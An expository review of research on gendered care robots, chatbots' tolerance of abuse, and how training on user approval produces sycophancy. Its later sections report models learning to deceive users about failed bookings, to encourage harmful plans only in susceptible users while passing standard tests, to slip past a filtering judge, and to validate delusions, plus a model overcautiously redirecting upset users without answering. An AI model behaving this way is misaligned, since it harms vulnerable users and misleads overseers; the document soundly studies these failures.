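Gendered design may also affect some users more than others. Neuroscience News' *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices* reports Penn State research in which service robots with typically male characteristics were more persuasive to women with a low sense of power. Big eyes and a rounded face weakened the effect. The article suggests that hotels and restaurants could use such findings to sell more or to avoid stereotyping. A care robot with this kind of influence could persuade a patient to take her tablets or to buy a subscription she doesn't need, although feeling powerless is not the same as being ill or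 isolated.

### Do gendered robots change what people think of each other?

Someone who says a long-haired robot should do care work is applying a belief she probably already held. To show that the robot reinforced this belief, researchers would have to measure her views about people afterwards and compare them with those of someone who saw a different robot. Perugia and Lisy list this among the gaps in the research.

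One online experiment tested whether a robot's voice affected the choice of a human carer among 222 people with a long-term health condition or disability. They watched a three-minute video of the robot Pepper, speaking in either a male or a female voice, help a woman with her exercises, and then said whom they would choose as their own carer. Men who heard the male voice were more likely than men who heard the female voice to choose a man or to have no preference. Women's choices did not reliably differ between the two voices.

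The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and participants made their choice minutes after the video. The experiment had no neutral version of the robot, so the male voice may have weakened a stereotype or the female voice may have strengthened one. Still, it measured a change in what people wanted from other people, which most research on robot gender has not measured.

### How developers and nurses deal with stereotypes

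For *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare* (2022), Weßel, Ellerich-Groppe and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals in German by video call. Four worked in technology development, four in marketing, two in nursing science and six in nursing services, mostly as managers or introducing new technology. The researchers sorted the answers into six approaches, which often overlapped within an interview.

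| Approach | What its supporters think | Weßel and colleagues' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A robot is a machine, and gender and age play no role | Designers who deny that stereotypes matter may build them in unawares |
| Functionalistic relativization | Users may see a gender in the robot, but only its usefulness matters | Users' perceptions can affect how useful it is |
| Explanation | Users will stop seeing a social being once someone explains how the robot works | This treats a normal human response as a lack of technical knowledge |
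| Neutralization | Robots should have no gender cues | Users tend to assign a gender anyway, as they do with Pepper |
| Stereotyping | Designers may use stereotypes to raise acceptance | This may manipulate reluctant users and reinforce discrimination |
| Queering | Robots should be as diverse as people and suit individuals, including those who don't fit social norms | Personalised robots may reproduce users' stereotypes, and unconventional ones may upset some users |

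The stereotyping approach is the clearest example of design optimised for acceptance, and the interviews give rare evidence that companies use it. One marketing professional said the company had deliberately made its robot childlike and cute, and called this the "Hello Kitty" track. Another said that people are nice and open towards children, and that Pepper benefits from this. Weßel and colleagues also describe Buddy, a 56-centimetre robot with the build and face of a toddler, which its maker advertises as a little helper for grandparents.

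Other interviewees didn't object to a female name or a different look if research showed that it made people more willing to accept the robot. Research mostly doesn't show this for gender. The interviewees said much less about age, but making a robot cute may have drawbacks. In *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes*, 120 people rated 80 robots and saw those with childlike features as warmer but less capable and less suited to performing tasks. In *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, a study based on interviews with older people and caregivers, some participants found robots childish and more appropriate for people with dementia. Participants also said that older people might feel judged if others saw them with one. A childlike robot that appeals to the relatives who buy it may therefore embarrass the older person who lives with it.

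Weßel and colleagues base their ethical analysis on autonomy, care and justice. Stereotypes threaten autonomy if designers use them to persuade someone to accept a robot they would otherwise have refused. They may improve care by making users comfortable and cooperative, or worsen it by making users uneasy. They are unjust if they help to keep women or older people in a lower position. Weßel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this last effect is scarce and inconclusive, so their case rests mainly on ethical argument. Part of that argument would hold even if robots never changed anyone's beliefs, because manipulating someone into accepting a robot can still be wrong.

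The queering approach raises the opposite problem. Weßel and colleagues ask whether roboticists have a duty to challenge stereotypes even if this makes users uncomfortable. It would be hard to justify making a frail woman uneasy in her own bathroom to improve other people's attitudes, especially without good evidence that this works. But if matching stereotypes adds little to acceptance, designers can usually avoid it without putting users off, so they may rarely have to make this choice.

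*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes two difficulties with letting users choose a voice. The developers of an AI facilitator for events had given it a male voice, and a colleague asked whether they could offer a female one. If only the voice differed, people would be choosing which gender they liked to hear in that role. If the developers also made the female version warmer and more deferential, they would build the stereotype into its personality. That version might also be less reliable, because training a language model to be warm can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users.

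### Machines that put up with abuse

Deference is more troubling when users are abusive. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a test in which the journalist Leah Fessler verbally abused Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home, all with female voices. None of them objected. The test predates today's language models, so it is a poor guide to how current assistants respond.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used an automatic filter to find the first clearly harmful message in each companion chatbot conversation it examined. That message usually came from the user. The chatbots went along with roughly 60–70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassing ones. Not all of these messages are abuse, since an adult may use a companion app for sexual role play, and a harassing message may be about an ex-husband instead of the chatbot. But the figures suggest that companion chatbots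 often tolerate language that would end a conversation between people.

Designers may have a commercial reason to keep robots and assistants tolerant of abuse. Perugia and Lisy describe an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which 118 people watched a robot refuse a morally dubious request. Men liked male robots that refused forcefully but did not like female robots that refused forcefully. If men also dislike forceful responses to insults from female-voiced products, a company that relies on user ratings would learn to make those products meek. That is a guess about companies, and the experiment did not involve abuse.

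### Does the abuse carry over to people?

Critics fear that machines that tolerate abuse make their users more abusive. A man might insult his assistant, get a mild or playful answer, and do it again because it amuses him or relieves his anger. The insults could become a habit that he carries into conversations with his wife, his carer or a woman at a call centre.

Some philosophers object to the abuse whether or not it spreads. Robert Sparrow draws on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms, as do Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues. On this view, someone who enjoys degrading a robot shaped like a woman is being cruel even though the robot feels nothing. Cappuccio and colleagues add that people can cultivate virtues and vices through relationships with robots, much as they can through relationships with other people.

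The point about expressing character does not need experimental support, although people can dispute it. Swearing at a printer is hardly a vice, and someone who shoots characters in a video game may be gentle. Much depends on what the person imagines they are doing. The point about forming character, however, is partly a prediction about behaviour, which could be wrong.

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* considers whether shouting at a chatbot brings a person relief, leaving him calmer with his family, or acts as practice, making him shout at them more. The paper judges practice more likely on the evidence so far. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* is more sceptical, arguing that the effect on real-life behaviour is unclear and depends on whether people fail to distinguish machines from humans.

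Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between robots and humans. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot. All of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with about two thirds in Milgram's best-known version, in which participants believed they were shocking a man. People who have different standards for robots may not carry their behaviour towards robots over to people, but the experiment did not examine how participants treated anyone afterwards.

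Two other sets of experiments did measure how people treated others after interacting with a bot. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 1,261 participants. Those who had worked with an AI then rated another person's work more harshly than those who believed they had worked with a human. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports two large experiments in which cooperative and uncooperative behaviour, by the participant or the bot, affected how participants later treated people. The effect of the participant's own behaviour is harder to interpret, because someone who is selfish with a bot may be selfish with everyone.

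These experiments make carry-over more plausible, but they tested cooperation and harsh judgment, not insults or sexual harassment. Tey and colleagues found their effect after ordinary creative work, so making assistants object to abuse would not necessarily prevent that effect. More recent research on robot abuse doesn't show whether abuse carries over either. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), for example, showed 201 people videos of others kicking or dismembering robots and studied how they judged those acts.

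The claim that tolerant machines make people abusive rests mostly on ethical argument and experiments with milder behaviour. No experiment appears to have given some people an assistant that tolerates abuse and others one that objects, then tracked how they treated the people around them. This gap matters especially for vulnerable users, because their carers would often be the ones abused.

Designers can still decide that an assistant should object. Perugia and Lisy favour the approach of Winkle and colleagues, who tested a female robot that responded firmly to inappropriate remarks. Girls found it more credible than a meeker version, and boys did not think less of it, so an assistant may be able to object without losing much acceptance. But the participants were school pupils watching a robot designed to interest them in university. A firm reply may only upset or confuse someone who swears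 because of dementia or, as Nina may have done, because of a stroke. And if someone in crisis is abusive to a chatbot, ending the conversation could leave them with nobody to talk to.

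## How training on user approval produces harmful agreement

Designers choose a care robot's voice and whether it should obey, but a chatbot's manner comes largely from training, so it can become too agreeable without anyone choosing this. If people rate agreement more highly than it deserves, training a chatbot on their ratings will produce sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Many users will find this merely annoying, but it is more dangerous for someone who wants to stop taking his medication and hopes to hear that this is a good idea.

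### How preference training works

A developer starts with a model that can already hold a conversation, collects two of its replies to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts people's choices. This score is the reply's reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

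probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the two rewards are equal, people should choose A 50% of the time. If A's reward is one point higher, they should choose A 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. The developer fits the reward model by looking for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable.

The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this gives:

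new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. At β = 0, the training has no effect. As β grows, the chatbot increasingly concentrates on the replies with the highest rewards.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Suppose a user believes something false, and the original model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that reply a reward 0.41 points higher. Training with β = 1 raises the chance of agreement from 50% to 60%. Training with β = 5, which optimises more strongly for reward, raises it to 88%, well above the rate at which raters preferred agreement.

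Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in general. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the procedure above.) For light training, their result comes to:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of correcting replies)

Here p is the original model's chance of agreeing. If the model almost never agrees that the Earth is flat, p is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify. The danger is greatest when the model agrees on some attempts and not on others. Under strong training, average rewards are no longer enough to predict whether agreement will increase, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can determine the result.

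The gap between the two average rewards comes only from raters' choices between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. It depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply, so strong preferences weigh more than weak ones. If raters slightly favour agreement in nine of ten pairs (55% to 45%) but overwhelmingly reject it in the other (5% to 95%), the learned reward will favour correction on average.

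Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of preference data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they did not test this. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is riskier than training on ratings from paid raters who did not write the prompts.

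Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or an objection from the user, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

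Preference training therefore doesn't always produce sycophancy, and should reduce it on most of these prompts. But the questions had clear right answers, and raters may find it harder to see what is wrong with an agreeable reply about a marriage or a diet. The mathematical results also assume unlimited data and perfect training, which no developer has.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

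A company can save money by training a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paying raters. The model's reward then depends on the people it is talking to, and influencing them is one way to raise it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that this incentive can exist even if the designers never intended manipulation. They add that a system may not act on the incentive, for example because its training was too limited.

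Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on user feedback would lead it to manipulate and deceive users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk with simulated users played by another language model. Each conversation lasted one or two turns. The simulated users gave feedback similar to a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only individual replies marked good or bad, rather than pairs of replies to compare. The experiments covered four tasks, with about 128,000 different conversation openings in total.

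| Task | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and likes encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings after enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
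| Political questions | Reveals an opinion through the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, except some about actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. Most had descriptions suggesting they were independent, and they gave good ratings to sound advice. The rest had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful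 plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

The researchers also had a version of the model write out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but anyone who relied on it to detect harmful advice would be poorly protected.

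### Why the average hides the harm

A small calculation shows why training can favour indulging so few people. Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies for a chatbot with 100 users. The first is honest with everyone, and the second differs only in indulging two susceptible users. On a scale from 0 to 1, those two rate honest replies 0.50 and indulgent ones 0.95, while the other 98 users rate either policy 0.80.

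honest policy: (98 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.794

indulgent policy: (98 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.803

Training on ratings favours the indulgent policy. Its average rating is only 0.009 higher, but indulging two users does not lower the ratings of the other 98. If the chatbot could not tell users apart and had to indulge everyone, the 98 might object, and a fall in their average rating from 0.80 to 0.79 would be enough for the honest policy to score higher. The harm therefore depends on the chatbot's ability to tell who is susceptible, which is easier when people confide in it.

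The developer is unlikely to notice the harm from the figures. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the developer would need roughly 30,000 for each version to detect a difference of 0.009 reliably, and would then take it for an improvement. Measuring wellbeing instead of approval would not help much if the developer still looked only at the average. If indulgence lowered the wellbeing of each of the two susceptible users by half a point on the same scale, the average would fall by 0.01. To see the harm, the developer would have to examine susceptible users separately, which requires knowing who they are.

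Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even the models trained only on susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model. When 2% of the users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

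The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried keeping the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every task. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the judge let through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

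### What simulated users cannot show

These experiments show that training on ratings that reward harmful behaviour can produce a harmful chatbot, but not how often real people give such ratings, because Williams and colleagues decided in advance what the simulated users would like. They concede that the advice task was unrealistic, since its users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more favourably. A real user might have a terrible experience and blame the chatbot for it.

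The users in the experiment were simulated, so none of them could be harmed, and a real person might ignore encouragement to take a drug or steal. Real users may also be harder to tell apart than the simulated ones, whose descriptions a language model wrote to be different. Or they may be easier to tell apart, because a companion chatbot can draw on months of conversations, while the model in the experiment saw a short description and a message or two.

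The researchers did not test real users because repeated rounds of training would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training taught models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct. The study makes it more plausible that people's ratings can reward deception, but its raters were not in distress.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

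On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

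Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. It did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI says it went ahead because of those positive signals. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

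Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that a company kept a harmful trait because users liked the product. But the account comes from OpenAI itself, which gave no figures, didn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, and didn't report whether anyone was harmed before the withdrawal. The company still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer who ignored complaints could easily end up with a worse chatbot.

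### How people rate conversations that may harm them

The update lasted only a few days. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where the first two authors worked. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate or leads the user to judge or act against their own values. A transcript seldom proves that this happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it.

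Severe cases, in which Claude confirmed delusions or invented information, or came close to doing so, occurred in only 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Most often, Claude sycophantically validated what the user said, for example by confirming a belief that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Invention was much rarer. In other conversations, users asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its verdict, or sent messages it had drafted for them without changing a word.

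Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. It was also more common when the user seemed vulnerable, and increased with the severity of the vulnerability. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The link between vulnerability and potential harm fits the worry about vulnerable users, but the same model judged both from the same transcript, which may have made the link look stronger than it is.

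Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, borrowed judgments or scripted actions all had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held across subjects.

Users gave lower ratings than average when the transcript suggested that they had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that was not theirs. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it gave higher ratings than average. Later feedback can therefore correct the training only when people realise that something has gone wrong. For example, a man who has cut off his family because a chatbot confirmed his suspicions may still approve of its advice.

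These figures do not prove that users liked the potentially harmful part, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

A further experiment suggests that companies can keep some of this bias out of the model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model to choose among them. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Its choices made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, whereas users had appeared to prefer them.

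### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

A company may also train a chatbot to be warm because it expects users to like warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The study tested the effect of a trait that preference training might favour, but did not use preference training itself, since nobody rated the replies.

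The warm models were on average 7.43 percentage points more likely than the original models to give wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and narrowed when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference. Warm models were also more likely to accept false beliefs, such as a sad user's belief that the Earth is flat. When users stated a false belief, the gap in wrong answers was 11 points.

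In separate tests, the warm models were about as good as the originals at mathematics and at refusing harmful requests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, which suggests warmth caused the errors. But cold replies are also more direct, and directness may improve accuracy.

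In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the first study lacked. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. Training on the original replies often reduced performance just as much. On a test of common misconceptions, one model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They argue that much of the loss comes from training a model on conversations unlike the tasks in the test.

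This weakens the case against warmth, but mainly for small models. The three models in the cold-style experiment were larger, and further training in general did not reduce their accuracy. Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. When they trained on conversations closer to the test tasks and made every reply warm, all three models became more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models whose tone varied with the subject did better on this test. In a single trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding empathy directly made it more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs.

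The finding about sad users is less certain. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions and tested six versions of two small models. On average, the remarks made the models slightly less sycophantic, but they also made medical reasoning less accurate in most versions. One untrained model's medical accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed upset users to crisis services without answering their questions. Emotional users may therefore get worse answers from overcautious models as well as from overly agreeable ones.

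Neither study measured whether people preferred the warmer models or acted on those models' mistakes. Finding out how flattering advice affects people's behaviour requires experiments with real participants.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Anthropic says in its summary of the disempowerment study, without giving figures, that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Over roughly the same period, from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common among those users rated. This could happen despite a decline in sycophancy if more people began bringing personal problems to Claude, or if the mix of people rating conversations changed. Sharma and colleagues found an increase even within the riskiest subjects, but could not identify the cause.

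Telling a model not to be sycophantic has had limited success. Shi and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions, including one that warned against sycophancy. Even with the most effective set, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a multiple-choice test, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 77% of the time. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants. A better test would give older and newer models the same conversations with vulnerable users and count how often each goes along with a harmful plan.

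## What flattering advice does to people in the wrong

After a quarrel, people often ask someone else whether they were in the wrong. A friend might kindly say they weren't, or might tell them to apologise. A chatbot that nearly always takes their side could make them surer they were right and leave the quarrel unresolved. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots side with their users, then tested how this affects people.

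Most earlier research on sycophancy tested whether models agreed with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues looked instead for approval of the user's actions, which can occur even when a model contradicts the user. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model answers that she did what was right for her, it flatters her by disagreeing with her.

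### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They began with 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Nearly all the human answers were highly rated comments from the discussion site Reddit, and a few came from professional advice columnists. GPT-4o then labelled each answer according to whether it explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The score leaves out answers that did neither, because human annotators could not label them consistently:

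endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

The average model's rate was about 87%, more than twice the humans' 39%. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 49% higher overall, but this figure is a difference in percentage points.

Most answers took no clear side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) lists the counts, so the rates can be recalculated with these answers included. The models then approved in 25% of their answers and disapproved in 3%, while humans approved in 12% and disapproved in 19%. The models approved more often than people did, but the larger difference was in how rarely they disapproved.

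The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask others to judge them. The top-voted comment on every post said the poster was in the wrong. The models cleared the poster 51% of the time. For example, GPT-4o commended the intentions of someone who had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers selected only posters whom the forum had condemned. The human rate is therefore 0% by construction, and answering at random would clear 50% of posters. To separate flattery from poor judgment, we would also need to know how often the models condemned posters whom the forum had cleared.

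The third test used 6,560 single sentences from an advice forum in which people described doing or planning something potentially harmful. The sentences covered 20 categories, including deception, illegality and self-harm. One person, for example, had considered adding a former supervisor's signature to some work and submitting it. The models' endorsement rate averaged 47% across all categories, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Most replies again took no clear side, and by the preprint's counts only about one in ten explicitly approved of the action. That is still a lot of approval for potentially harmful actions, although a sentence taken from a longer post can make an action sound better or worse than the full post would.

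Approval can also be hard to recognise because a reader can mistake it for analysis. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

### Three experiments with 2,405 people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, which means that they had published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

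In the first, 804 people each read one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, about relatives, housework, parenting or social expectations, and imagined being the person who had posted it. The forum had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's replies had said they were in the right. Some participants read GPT-4o's original reply. Others read a reply saying they were in the wrong, which GPT-4o had written in the same style using the forum's arguments. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine.

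In the second experiment, the researchers gave 801 people the same conflicts and the machine-like replies. This time, they told some that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of live conversation. To take part, they had to remember an experience very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show. Both versions of the chatbot were GPT-4o with different instructions. The flattering version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version had to treat them as the opposite.

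Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour was and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair rating combined their willingness to apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Participants also judged the adviser, including their performance trust (the belief that it is capable and dependable) and moral trust (the belief that it is honest and well-meaning). They rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering version than with the critical one.

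| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

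With the flattering version, people felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right in the three experiments, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. All these differences were statistically significant. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. These messages were the study's closest measure of behaviour, but participants were writing to imaginary people.

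Whose side the reply took affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly tone made no reliable difference. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they thought a person had written it, but this belief made no difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the live chats, the flattering version encouraged people to think about how the other person saw things in fewer than 10% of its messages.

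### Users preferred the chatbot that made them less sorry

People trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again, even though it left them less willing to make amends. A company that compared the two versions by ratings or return visits would therefore keep the flattering one. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is much better evidence than correlations between questionnaire answers or the link between thumbs-up ratings and risky conversations with Claude.

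Users also seem not to notice the flattery. In the live experiment, 7% of those who had talked to the flattering version spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical version. In the second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

Still, these results show only that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that tells them they behaved badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave 500 people a wider choice. Each had a short conversation with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which. Asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say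 it gave the most useful advice.

More flattery does not always attract more users, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to flatter more, and participants found the more flattering one less useful and less enjoyable. That chatbot was also much more flattering than the 102 other models they tested, and they found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. They suggest that companies may already supply about as much flattery as users want. If so, competition for users would tend to keep flattery at its present level, which Cheng and colleagues consider harmful.

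### Compared with what?

The weakest part of the experiments is the critical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann object that there was also no group without an AI. The experiments therefore cannot show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing.

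Another difficulty with the live experiment is that the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a case, and nobody established that the participant was at fault. The critical version of the chatbot condemned the user whatever had happened, so it would have pushed a woman towards apologising to a jealous boyfriend who was angry that she had seen an old friend. Greater willingness to make amends is an improvement only if the person did something wrong, which is clearer in the imagined conflicts than in the real ones.

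The comparison is still useful because ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, when the researchers gave them the live conversations, approved of users' actions at rates much closer to the flattering version's than to the critical version's. The experiments therefore give a rough idea of how people's reactions would change if a typical chatbot of 2025 became far more critical, but not of how they would change if it became fair.

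Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict in a single conversation, those who talked to the flattering version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The study did not measure willingness to apologise, so it does not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but it suggests that much of the gap they found may have come from the effect of the critical chatbot.

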